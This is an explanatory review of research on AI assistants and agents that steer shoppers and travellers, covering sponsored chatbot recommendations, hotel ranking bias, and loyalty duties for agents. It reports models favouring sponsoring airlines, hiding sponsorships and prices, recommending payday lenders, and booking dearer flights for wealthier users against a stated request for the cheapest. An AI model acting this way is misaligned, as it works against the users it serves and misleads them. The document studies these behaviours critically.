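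The ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini increased spending even though the researchers had not instructed them to. Zac and Gal attribute the increase partly to which products people saw. Amazon's search tends to favour bestsellers, while the assistants drew attention to established brands, which often cost more. This resembles popularity bias more than commercial steering, since no seller had to pay for the recommendation.

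The customised version also used arguments, suggesting to one person looking for a black T-shirt that a slightly more expensive one might last longer and save money in the end. That may be good advice, but the assistant had been given a reason to offer it whether or not it was true.

People who used an assistant spent more than those who searched, even though the assistant users reported less trust and found the task harder. An operator that tracks only trust in its assistant could therefore overlook an effect on what people buy.

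### Adverts woven into the answer

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked products into its answers to ordinary questions. Someone planning a trip to Seoul, for example, would get an itinerary that included a travel brand. The chatbot assigned each conversation to one of 576 detailed topics and picked one of ten products for that topic at random, to imitate an auction. It also inferred the user's interests, demographics and personality from what they typed, and used this profile to tailor the promotion.

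Tang and colleagues randomly assigned 179 people to a chatbot without adverts, one with unlabelled adverts, or one with adverts and an on-screen disclosure. Participants rated the answers with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than those without adverts. With the disclosure, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Yet even with the disclosure, 49 percent of participants noticed no adverts. Many noticed the chatbot mentioning products but did not think of this as advertising.

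Very few participants clicked on the disclosure. Several asked the chatbot about the adverts or tried to change their privacy settings by typing a request. This makes sense in a chat, where users do everything else by typing, but it means relying on the suspect model for accurate information about its own behaviour. After learning what the chatbot had done, participants called the practice manipulative and deceptive.

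Labels had a clearer effect in Tang and colleagues' study, which measured what people thought of the chatbot, than in Salvi and colleagues' ebook experiment, which recorded what people chose. The results are compatible because a person may trust a labelled recommendation less and still follow it, particularly if checking the alternatives would take effort.

### From instructed models to deployed products

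The three experiments differ in what they can reveal about the assistants people use every day:

| Experiment | Source of the influence | What people did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebooks | Researchers' instruction to promote random books | Chose a book they expected to receive | Far more sponsored choices |
| Clothing | Ordinary assistants, and one with an instruction to promote dearer items | Spent from a budget they could keep | Higher spending, similar ratings |
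| General questions | Researchers' instruction to weave in products | Rated a chatbot's answers | Higher ratings without a label, lower trust with one |

The researchers wrote the promotional instructions in the ebook and general-question experiments. The results show what an operator could do with a commercially available model, but not that any company has done it. Writing such an instruction takes minutes. Across the three studies, only the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in the clothing experiment were tested as their makers had released them, and adverts did not cause the rise in spending there.

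None of the studies tested ChatGPT's adverts, which appear outside the answer and which the model doesn't argue for, so the 61.2 percent figure doesn't apply to them. Chat placement is a closer comparison and had only a small effect, but its sponsored books appeared among the recommendations themselves. A Sponsored Agent is most like labelled persuasion, but its users have chosen to talk to one particular business, whereas the ebook readers had asked for help with a whole catalogue.

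Most of the published figures on how ChatGPT's adverts perform come from OpenAI and its partners, who measure success for the advertiser. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that WeightWatchers paid 15.3 percent less for each customer it attributed to these adverts than for customers from paid search. Some of the attributed sales might have happened without the adverts. OpenAI is exploring experiments that compare regions, which could show how many sales the adverts add. To judge whether those extra customers chose well, researchers would also need to know what they would have bought without the advert and how satisfied they were with their purchases.

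## Travel rankings and AI-made itineraries

Travellers have less protection against poor recommendations than most shoppers. Many people book only one or two big trips a year, so they have few chances to learn which site advises them well, and a site loses little future business by advising them badly. Hotels also differ in more ways than simple products such as batteries, and guests discover problems such as street noise only after they arrive. By then prices have changed, and guests can't easily find out what else they could have booked.

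Early choices also limit later ones. Someone who books a flight that lands at midnight needs a hotel with a late check-in and probably a taxi. If the hotel is on the edge of the city, they will spend part of each day getting to the centre. A poor recommendation at the start can make the whole trip worse, even if the later ones are good.

Switching to another booking site may not help travellers much. Two groups, Booking Holdings and Expedia Group, account for more than 85 percent of bookings made through online travel agents in Europe, according to a survey of 2,713 hotels by the European hotel association HOTREC, reported in The Hospitality Tribune's *HOTREC study finds Booking Holdings and Expedia Group capture 85% of Europe's* (2026). HOTREC wants stricter enforcement of EU rules on large platforms, so it has an interest in the result.

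### Hotels that nobody opens

Hotels near the top of a list get more bookings, which may be because of their position or because they are better hotels. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, separated the two explanations with data from an Expedia experiment. Between November 2012 and June 2013, the site showed some customers its usual ranking and others a list in random order. The data cover 166,036 searches, about a third of them with random lists.

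Even when Expedia listed hotels in random order, people clicked more on those near the top. The first five hotels were about 6 percentage points more likely to get a click than similarly priced and rated hotels below twentieth place. But once someone had clicked on a hotel, its position made no difference to whether they booked it. In Expedia's usual ranking, higher-ranked hotels also got more bookings per click, probably because the site had put more suitable hotels there. Without the random lists, part of the effect of that suitability would have looked like an effect of position.

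People may click on the top hotels because they expect them to be better, or because looking further takes effort. Ursu tested this using advertisements for discounted rooms in unnamed hotels, which Expedia usually placed in fixed positions such as fifth. The advertisement pushed the next hotel down the page without changing its rank among the named hotels. That hotel got fewer clicks, which suggests effort was the reason. This assumes customers ignored the advertisement when judging how highly Expedia rated each hotel, but some may have trusted whatever was higher on the page.

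The published version of *The Power of Rankings* estimates that each step down the list costs the customer the equivalent of $1.92 on average. If the cost is similar at every position, looking at a hotel ten places further down takes about $19 worth of effort. The estimate may be too low because the data leave out searches with no clicks.

These results suggest that a booking site influences people mainly by deciding which hotels they examine. Once customers had clicked on a hotel, they judged it on its merits regardless of its position in the list, but most clicked on very few. Only 7 percent of searches included more than one click, although some people may have searched several times. If a site moves a suitable hotel from third place to thirtieth because of commission, many guests will never find out that they would have preferred it.

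The site's interests and the customer's also overlap. Ursu estimated that ranking hotels by their expected value to customers would make customers better off and increase Expedia's bookings by at least 2.55 percent.

### Hotels that are cheaper elsewhere

A booking site earns no commission if a guest finds a hotel there and then books more cheaply on the hotel's own website, so it has a reason to discourage hotels from offering lower prices elsewhere. *Hotel Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection* (Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger, 2018) examined whether hotels that offer lower prices elsewhere rank lower on Booking.com and Expedia.

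The study collected daily search results for 250 cities, mostly in Europe, from July 2016 to January 2017, and took prices on other sites from the comparison service Kayak. Where a hotel's direct price was available, it was lower than Booking.com's in about 27 percent of cases, by about 12 percent on average.

Booking.com and Expedia both ranked a hotel lower when its price was lower elsewhere. The team compared each hotel with itself over time to rule out lasting differences between hotels as the cause. A hotel that charged 10 percent more on Booking.com than on its own site fell by about one place on Booking.com, and the same price difference on Expedia lowered a hotel by about three places. These are small changes in lists where the average position was over 100. In a second analysis that focused on the top ten positions, the effect on Booking.com was about as large as losing 0.3 points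 from a review score out of 10.

Paying more commission had a much larger effect. The same hotel ranked about 75 places higher when it belonged to Booking.com's Preferred Partner Program than when it didn't. More expensive rooms also ranked higher on Booking.com, other things being equal, but lower on Expedia. Hunold and colleagues take this as a sign that Expedia gives more weight to what suits the guest, and Booking.com to its own margin.

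Hotels that charged less elsewhere may have ranked lower because they received fewer bookings through the sites, rather than because the sites were punishing them. Booking.com had promised several competition authorities that it would not rank hotels directly by whether they kept their prices equal across sites. But a ranking that predicts bookings can still move a hotel down when guests see a room on Booking.com and then book it more cheaply elsewhere, because Booking.com records fewer bookings for that hotel. Hunold and colleagues adjusted for recent bookings but could not be sure that this removed the effect.

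The cause matters for judging the site's intentions, but the guest is worse off either way. A system that served only the guest would have no reason to demote a hotel for being cheaper elsewhere, and might even point out the lower price. Demotion could also discourage hotels from offering such discounts. Authorities or parliaments in several European countries had banned contracts that stopped hotels from charging less on their own websites, and demotion can have much the same effect.

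### The British action on booking sites

In October 2017, Britain's competition and consumer regulator, the CMA, announced an investigation into hotel booking sites. It had earlier found that people typically believe comparison sites are unbiased. According to the CMA's *Principles for businesses offering online accommodation booking services*, some sites did not reveal that payments could affect their rankings. Others said they received payments but not what effect these had, or put the information in their terms and conditions.

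In February 2019, Expedia, Booking.com, Agoda, Hotels.com, ebookers and trivago agreed to change their practices by September. The CMA did not find that they had broken the law, which only a court could decide, and the sites did not admit to doing so. They promised to:

- tell customers when commission had affected the order of results
- include all compulsory charges in the headline price
- advertise only genuine discounts
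- stop giving a false impression of how popular or scarce rooms were

Some sites placed sold-out hotels among the results to make people hurry. Others told customers how many people were looking at a hotel without explaining that those people might want different dates.

Under the regulator's principles, a site must tell customers if payments may affect the order in which hotels appear, even if only to break ties. This notice must be in text that customers can see without clicking or moving the cursor. The site must also label any hotel that has paid for a specific position. It can still give commission as much weight as it likes in the ranking, without revealing that weight.

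The regulator can now impose penalties itself. Since April 2026, it has ordered more than £2.3 million in redress and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines across all industries (Cochrane, *Direct consumer enforcement*, 2026). Its new investigations include Ryanair, Virgin Atlantic and the rail booking site Trainline. The labelling of paid rankings is also still disputed in the EU. On 21 October 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings against Booking.com, partly to examine whether it clearly labels listings as advertisements when their higher position is paid for (The Brussels Times, *EU investigates Booking.com for alleged failings in tackling fraud, ad transparency*, 2026).

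### From a request to a booking link

Travellers can now ask an AI assistant to plan a whole trip instead of just listing hotels. Wu, Liu and colleagues note in *Ads in AI Chatbots* (2026) that Expedia, Booking.com and Trip.com all launched AI travel assistants in 2023. They also cite research showing that people seek information or practical guidance in nearly half of their conversations with general assistants, though this category covers much more than travel.

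Suppose someone asks an AI travel planner, "Plan three days in Lisbon in May. I like good food and quiet hotels, and I don't want to spend too much." Products differ, but a typical one would go through five steps.

First, the planner turns the request into requirements. The traveller has not specified an airport, a district or a budget, so the planner has to ask or guess. If it takes "not too much" to mean 150 euros a night, it makes the more expensive hotels look reasonable before recommending any.

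Second, the planner gathers candidate places from what the model learned in training, from a web search or from the operator's own database. If that database contains mainly things the operator can sell, the candidates may not include a free viewpoint that earns no commission or a family restaurant without online booking.

Third, it arranges the places into a route, taking account of distances and opening hours. The order can favour a business even when it seems to follow from geography. For example, a route that reaches a partner's restaurant at one o'clock makes lunch there the obvious choice.

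Fourth, the planner looks for rooms, tickets and tables it can book, and it may replace its first choice with something similar from a partner. This helps the traveller if the first choice is full, but steers them if the first choice merely pays less commission. The finished itinerary would probably look the same in both cases.

Finally, it adds a booking link, which may lead to a site that charges more than the hotel does. The traveller sees only one price, where a comparison site would have shown several.

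An itinerary usually has only one hotel for each night. If Ursu is right that effort keeps people from looking further down a list, they are even less likely to look for hotels outside the itinerary, because that would mean starting a new search and perhaps changing the route.

### Why itineraries may favour famous places

An AI travel planner can leave out good places even if no one has paid to influence it. In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) analyse mathematically how recommenders that use transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, can amplify popularity. Small differences in how often items appear in the data can become large differences in how often the system recommends them.

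Suppose a castle appears in 60 percent of past itineraries and a tile museum in 40 percent. If an AI planner chose between them with probabilities proportional to the squares of those figures, it would recommend the castle 69 percent of the time. If travellers followed its advice and the company trained the next version on their trips, the castle's share would grow again. Han and colleagues warn that less popular options may be the first to disappear in such a cycle.

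Their analysis is theoretical and covers systems that predict a user's next choice from past ones, not conversational travel planners. It gives a reason to expect popularity bias in itineraries but doesn't measure it. The same mechanism might favour large hotel chains, which appear in more text than small guesthouses do. In Zac and Gal's clothing experiment, assistants similarly drew attention to established brands.

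Popularity bias can help a first-time visitor, who may well want to see the most famous sights. It also makes paid bias harder to detect. A famous hotel chain may appear in many itineraries because people often write about it or because it pays a higher commission.

### How small substitutions add up

The table shows a hypothetical planner's choices for a three-day trip, with prices in euros. The traveller would like the two options in each row equally well apart from the differences shown.

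| Part of the trip | Best option | Planner's option | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return flight | 180 | 195, landing an hour later | 15 |
| Hotel, two nights | 220, in the centre | 238, fifteen minutes away | 18 |
| Transfers to and from the airport | 4, by metro | 18, by car | 14 |
| Museum on day 1 | 12, from the museum | 20, through a partner | 8 |
| Walk on day 2 | Free, without a guide | 15, with a guide | 15 |
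| Lunch on day 3 | 18 | 25 | 7 |
| **Total** | **434** | **511** | **77** |

No single change costs more than 18 euros, but together they make the trip 18 percent more expensive. The traveller also loses an hour by landing later, and another hour if they make four journeys between the hotel and the centre.

Someone who looked for an alternative only when an item seemed more than 20 euros too expensive would accept the whole plan. Even a careful traveller might see nothing wrong with the car, which is good advice given that the metro doesn't go near the hotel. An auditor who checked each item against the best choice available at that stage would therefore miss the 14 euros for the car and the extra hour of travel, both caused by the choice of hotel. To find the full loss, the auditor would have to compare the whole trip with the best trip available.

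The planner saved the traveller an evening of work, which may be worth more than 77 euros, but one designed to serve only the traveller would have saved the 77 euros as well.

### An assistant with sponsoring airlines

Wu and colleagues tested what language models do when an operator's interests conflict with a traveller's. They describe seven situations in which an assistant could favour a sponsor:

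- recommending a more expensive sponsored product over an equally good one
- interrupting a purchase to suggest a sponsor
- describing the sponsor's product too favourably
- concealing the sponsorship
- hiding a drawback, such as a high price
- sending the user to a sponsor for help that the assistant could give itself
- promoting a sponsor that is likely to harm the user

They examined the first five with flights and the last two with other services.

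In the first experiment, a model acted as the assistant on a flight booking site, with instructions to prioritise three sponsoring airlines chosen at random in each trial. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to suggest one of two economy flights with similar times. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699. The paper describes the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, but at these prices it cost between 1.7 and 3 times as much. The team tested 23 models and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of customer and level of reasoning.

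Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The table's first column of figures shows the average rates for five newer models. The other columns come from a second experiment, in which the customer had already asked to book the cheaper flight. The ranges cover different customers and levels of reasoning, and the last two columns count only responses that mentioned the sponsored flight.

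| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Mentioned it to a customer who had chosen the other | Described it more favourably | Did not reveal the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 31–99% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

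It is unclear how often Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned the sponsored flight, because the paper's text gives 28 percent for poorer customers and 50 percent for richer ones, both below the range in its table.

On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1 percent of customers with high-status jobs, such as neurosurgeons, and to 48.6 percent of customers such as warehouse workers. The gap was 57 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Wealth may not explain the whole gap, because the neurosurgeon might be flying to a concert while the warehouse worker had to deal with a family emergency.

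The overall result may partly reflect models following instructions, since one version of the instructions read "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". Wu and colleagues regard this as a suggestion that leaves the model free to put the customer first. The large differences between models support this interpretation, but an operator could reasonably expect a model to follow such a request. Two softer or differently worded versions did not significantly change the results.

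The basic instructions did not mention commission. In a further test, the team told models that the site would earn 1, 10 or 20 percent of the ticket price, and varied the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000. They then described each model's choices with the equation

$$P = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r c_s\right)$$

where $P$ is the chance of recommending the sponsored flight and $\sigma$ converts the sum in brackets into a probability. The sponsored flight costs $c_s$ and the other $c_n$, the customer's wealth is $w$ and the commission rate is $r$. A model with a high $\alpha$ tends to favour the sponsor whatever the stakes. A high $\beta$ means that it responds to how much the extra cost matters to the customer, and a high $\gamma$ that it responds to what the site earns.

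If one flight costs $1,350 and another costs $600, the $750 difference is 15 percent of the wealth of a traveller with $5,000, but less than half a percent for one with $200,000. The site's commission ranges from $13.50 to $270.

Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but they responded much less consistently to the commission rate. This may partly be because some already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly make them recommend it more. Still, an airline paying a 1 percent commission might get much the same promotion as one paying 20 percent, because the instructions name it. An ordinary ranking formula that adds a weighted margin to each score would give the airline paying 20 percent a much larger boost.

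Models sometimes recommended sponsored flights that customers could not afford. They did so 21.4 percent of the time on average when the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, and 31.5 percent of the time when the customer could afford neither.

Telling models to act only in the customer's interests reduced the rate of sponsored recommendations for many of them, though often not to zero. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, the instruction usually raised the rate, often to above 90 percent. An operator that wants an honest assistant therefore can't rely on the instruction alone and has to test how the model responds to it.

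### When the traveller has already chosen

The second experiment resembles a later stage of planning, when a traveller has picked a flight and wants the assistant to book it. Mentioning an alternative can be useful, but the alternative here cost far more and offered no clear advantage. The team found no false statements about prices, journey times or stopovers. Checking for lies would have missed most of the promotion, as it would have with the ebook chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' experiment.

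In responses that mentioned the sponsored flight, models hid its price about 21 percent of the time and left out the sponsorship about 65 percent of the time. Older or weaker models accounted for most of the hidden prices. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the five models in the table to recommend the sponsored flight in the first experiment, and it hardly ever praised that flight more than the other, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. A model can therefore be relatively fair in what it recommends and still leave customers unaware of the operator's interest. However, the instructions did not ask for disclosure, and a real site might put a label beside the answer.

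In the remaining tests, the instructions told models to promote sponsors only when they believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. All the models solved a mathematics problem when asked, but Grok 4.1 Fast also mentioned a sponsored study service in 47 percent of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 39 percent, while GPT-5.1 never did. When people in financial trouble asked for help, nine of the ten models tested, including GPT-5.1, recommended sponsored payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, at least 60 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1 percent of cases. Since a model can avoid one kind of promotion and readily engage in another, a good result with flights would not show that it gives fair advice about travel insurance.

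### Looking for paid bias in real planners

These experiments are not direct evidence of paid bias in the planners that travellers use. Wu and colleagues wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves, and no real customers saw the answers or booked a flight. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Price was almost the only difference between the flights, so the better choice was easy to identify. In a real itinerary, a more expensive flight might land earlier or allow more luggage, and an auditor would have to know how much the traveller valued those benefits. The method that Hunold and colleagues used for hotel rankings would avoid much of this difficulty. An auditor could send a planner the same request many times before and after a hotel joined a partner programme, and count how often the hotel appeared. If it appeared much more often afterwards, while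 similar hotels outside the programme did not, the hotel's quality would be unlikely to explain the increase.

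## Loyalty in agents that choose or buy for a person

Someone who asks an AI agent to book a flight may never see the flights it rejected. Economists and lawyers call the person who hands over a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that people delegate when they lack the skills for a task or when someone else can do it more efficiently. In both cases the work is hard for them to check, so they need the agent to be loyal as well as able.

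An AI agent can be called loyal if it meets three conditions:

- It pursues the aims that the user has stated.
- It uses the user's data only for those aims.
- It reveals conflicts of interest, such as a commission that its operator earns on some flights but not on others.

These conditions concern what the agent does, so they apply even if software has no motives. An agent can still meet them if it makes an honest mistake, such as missing a cheap fare because an airline's website failed to load.

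### Where disloyalty comes from

An agent's operator may be paid to have it favour sponsors, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, where models followed instructions to favour sponsoring airlines. Even naming a different principal can affect an agent's choices. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a result from Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026). AI agents are normally less likely to choose an item labelled "Sponsored", but this effect weakens when their instructions say they work for a booking platform.

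Sellers can influence an agent through the way they present their products, without any deal with its operator. A model may also have learned habits in training that work against its user, although nobody paid for or intended them.

The remedy for a disloyal agent depends on why it is disloyal. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) proposes agents with no obligations to platforms, which could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. That would address disloyalty caused by payment, but any bias in the model itself would remain.

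### Dearer options for wealthier users

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) reports one such habit in about 325,000 experiments on 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. The agents chose from fixed lists of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, 200 Colorado health insurance plans and 200 computer science doctoral programmes.

Each user was one of 32 invented people, all called Alex, who differed in their finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each trait had two values, and the 32 profiles covered every combination. Every wealthy Alex therefore had a poor counterpart with the same other four traits.

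The requests gave no hint of Alex's wealth, and nobody told the agents to take it into account. Some requests were for any flight, others for the cheapest, the most comfortable or one under $200. Depending on the experiment, the agent had no information about Alex, could look up a profile or could read up to ten emails. For example, an email headed "Your Annual Tax Filing" included capital gains of $847,000 for a wealthy Alex and wages of $31,400 for a poor one.

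Each agent recommended five options, and the researchers calculated

$$\Delta = \bar{P}_{\text{wealthy}} - \bar{P}_{\text{poor}}$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the average price of the recommendations to each group of 16 people. If the wealthy group's flights averaged $350 and the poor group's $250, the gap $\Delta$ would be $100. Unlike personalised pricing, this gap comes entirely from what the agent picked, because each flight cost the same for everyone.

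When the agents could look up the full profile, eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain with reliable results. Some models invented items that weren't on the list, so the researchers excluded those results. The table shows the gap for three models.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Flights, with finances hidden | Flights, when asked for the cheapest |
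|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $4 | $20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $17 | $208 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | −$11 | $21 |

More capable models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect overall, while GPT-5.5 had a flight gap of $92. The smallest Qwen model had almost no gap, but it looked up the user's finances in only 30 percent of trials. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87 percent and still had a flight gap of $13, so an agent can look up a user's finances without acting on them.

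The price gap for flights and insurance came mostly from more expensive recommendations to wealthy users, which is not what we would expect if the agents were mainly protecting poorer users from prices they couldn't afford. Compared with recommendations from agents that knew nothing about the user, flights were $85 more expensive for the wealthy and $51 cheaper for the poor. Insurance was $172 a month more expensive for the wealthy and $14 cheaper for the poor, though the $14 difference could be due to chance. Doctoral programmes were the only category in which the poorer group's recommendations moved more.

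The agents could also infer a person's wealth from emails. They showed no significant gap when they saw only the subject lines, but after opening two emails, Claude Opus 4.8 had a flight gap of $248. With the whole inbox, the gap fell to $59. The researchers suspect that agents open the financial emails first and that the other emails dilute the impression. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97 percent of the trials that limited it to two emails.

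### Asking for the cheapest flight or hiding one's finances

When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave five recommendations, which averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor users. The cheapest flight on the list was $91. The five cheapest flights would average somewhat more than that, but they are the same for everyone, so there should have been no gap between the two groups. The models' responses rarely indicated that anything besides price had affected the recommendations.

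Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the model may interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user can comfortably afford. A $200 limit almost closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap shrank partly because a price limit leaves less room for any difference.

Hiding the user's finances removed nearly all of the flight gap, whereas hiding other traits usually left it intact and sometimes widened it. For GPT-5.5, hiding the user's job raised the insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month. To prevent the effect, a user would therefore have to know which information caused it and keep that information out of both the profile and the inbox.

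### Whether this is steering

Nobody paid the agents or their operators in these experiments, so the results are not evidence of commercial steering. Priyanshu and colleagues call the behaviour "adversarial delegation" because the personal information that makes an agent useful also lets it act against its user. Whether the agents in these experiments did act against their users depends on what the users wanted.

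A non-stop flight that costs $90 more and saves three hours is a good buy for someone who values an hour at $50, but not for someone who values it at $20, so a loyal agent that knew this would book them different flights. If wealthier people tend to value their time more, good service would produce some gap between the fares booked for richer and poorer travellers. View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* similarly objects to Wu and colleagues' study that the lowest price isn't always best for the traveller. Models can also adapt sensibly to different users. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), price counted most when the model was choosing for a family on a budget, and environmental certification counted most when it was choosing for an eco-conscious couple.

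Priyanshu and colleagues accept that the gap alone doesn't show harm, because they measured prices, not how satisfied users would have been. This defence is reasonable when the user says only "Find me a flight", but wealth is a crude guide to taste. Many rich people fly economy, and the agent could have asked what the user preferred.

Extra comfort doesn't justify choosing a more expensive flight when the user asks for the cheapest one, because they have already said how much that comfort is worth to them on this trip. Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly broke the first condition of loyalty here. The breach was about a tenth as large for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, so most of their overall gap must have come from requests that didn't ask for a low price.

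The second condition is harder to apply. The paper argues that using an email about a pension to choose a flight misuses the information, even if the user benefits, because the email came from a different context. That seems too strict for someone who connected their inbox so that the agent could take their circumstances into account, though the agent doesn't need to read their tax return to find the lowest fare.

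A tendency like this can turn into commercial steering without any change to the model. An operator that earned 5 percent on each ticket would make about $10 more on a flight that cost $198 more. If the operator noticed this and kept the model for that reason, wealthy users would be getting more expensive flights because those flights earned the operator more.

### How position and wording sway shopping agents

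Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to find out what influences agents. Each page showed eight real Amazon products in two rows of four. The researchers shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly added tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". The agents ran on models from 2025 and were told to buy whatever would suit a typical person.

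The agents were more likely to choose products with lower prices and higher ratings. "Sponsored" tags made them less likely to choose a product, and endorsements made them more likely to. They all favoured the top row but preferred different columns. If all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would pick the one at the top left an estimated 37 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 about 11 percent. An agent with no position bias would pick it 12.5 percent of the time. Telling agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when agents received a plain list of product data instead of a page.

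This position bias doesn't favour any particular seller, so by itself it looks more like a fault than disloyalty, but it does give power to whoever arranges the page. The bias can also change when a model is updated, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference moved from the bottom row to the top, so test results from last month's model may not apply to today's.

More recent evidence suggests that agents are less sensitive to position than people are. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The agents examined more products than people did, and a low rank did less to reduce the chance that they would examine a product. They were most likely to skip products in the middle of the list. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models did little reasoning. More reasoning generally costs the operator more,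 so the operator has a conflict of interest with the shopper even if no seller pays it.

The wording of a product's description can also affect what an agent buys. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite a product's description using data on competitors' sales, leaving the product itself unchanged. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Some rewrites may have given the agent useful information, which can't be determined from sales figures. But *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), which controlled the difference in quality between options, found that irrelevant cues could sway even highly capable models toward a worse option.

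An agent can also weaken its user's position by revealing too much. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, argue that sellers can infer how much a person would pay from how an agent describes that person. An agent that asks a hotel for a room for "a surgeon celebrating an anniversary" shares those details to get a suitable room, but they may also lead the hotel to charge more.

### Adverts in the tools that agents use

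Agents often search and compare products by calling outside services, many of which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tools. A service can put adverts in its results, and the agent reads them before the user does. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of adverts on 579 of the 101,363 openly accessible MCP servers, or 0.57 percent. Of those 579, 226 returned adverts in response to test queries. Among MCP software packages that people can install themselves, 52 of 122,656 served adverts.

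Adverts are therefore rare across servers, but the count gives a popular shopping tool the same weight as one that nobody uses. It also leaves out nearly 160,000 servers that require a login.

The team identified 173 advertising networks aimed at agents and chat apps. But on about half of the 226 servers, the operator had inserted the adverts itself, mostly as links that earn it a commission if someone buys. Such a link doesn't prove steering, because the operator may have attached it to a product that would have appeared anyway.

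The larger problem is disclosure, as only 9.3 percent of the 6,499 adverts carried an explicit sponsored label. The team also checked whether each advert named the advertiser, gave the reason for showing it, stated the commercial relationship and was separated from ordinary results. Including the label, 42.2 percent of adverts had none of these five disclosures. About 65 percent of the links hid where they led. Many tools changed their adverts when the topic changed or when the query showed an intention to buy, but each tool's labelling stayed the same.

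An agent can't tell the user about a conflict of interest if its tools hide it. Even when a tool labels a paid item, the model may leave the label out of its answer, though the study didn't test how often this happens. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard label for each paid item in MCP results, so that the app can show it to the user regardless of what the model writes.

### A legal duty of loyalty

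A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must with a client. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, argue that companies that develop or run AI agents should have this duty whenever an agent acts on a user's behalf. They would have to:

- disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent
- not steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests
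- use data from the task only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agrees to something else
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services

The duty would fall on the companies because software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages. Existing agency law probably wouldn't impose this duty. An agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly, which users of an AI agent don't do, so the proposal needs new legislation. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) likewise treats agency law as a description of harms to avoid and goals to meet, not as rules to apply directly.

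Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with sectors such as health and finance, where professionals already have fiduciary duties, so an agent that books flights might not be covered for some time. The AI AGENT Act, a draft bill that US Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026, is broader. It would set up a register of agent providers and prohibit agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment. It was still a discussion draft in August.

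Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, also argue for fiduciary duties. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* allows an alternative, in which an agent may work for a company as long as its users understand that it does. That would suit a shop's own assistant better than an agent with access to someone's inbox and bank card.

### Who pays for a loyal agent

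Commissions and adverts help keep many services free. If a strict duty of loyalty ruled them out, operators would need another source of income, presumably subscriptions, and people who couldn't afford to subscribe might be left with disloyal agents.

A milder rule could allow commissions but require them to be equal. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, an adviser who earns the same from either product recommends the one that fits the customer better. A flat fee for each hotel booking would give an agent no reason to prefer one hotel to another. But the agent would still have a reason to recommend a trip to someone who would be better off staying at home.

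### What counts as the user's interest

A person's best interests can differ from what they asked for. Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest flight, but its connection is so short that they will probably miss it. If the agent books that flight, it follows its instructions but serves the traveller badly. If it books a more expensive one without telling them, it overrides their stated aim, much as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, though for a better reason. A loyal agent would explain the problem and ask. But an agent that asks about every such choice saves its user little time, so a workable duty of loyalty would need a threshold for how much must be at stake before the agent checks.

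It is also not always obvious who the user is. An employee who books a business trip may want comfort, while the employer who pays for it wants a low fare. Fiduciary law can handle divided loyalties, but someone has to decide in advance whose instructions come first.

### How to prove a breach
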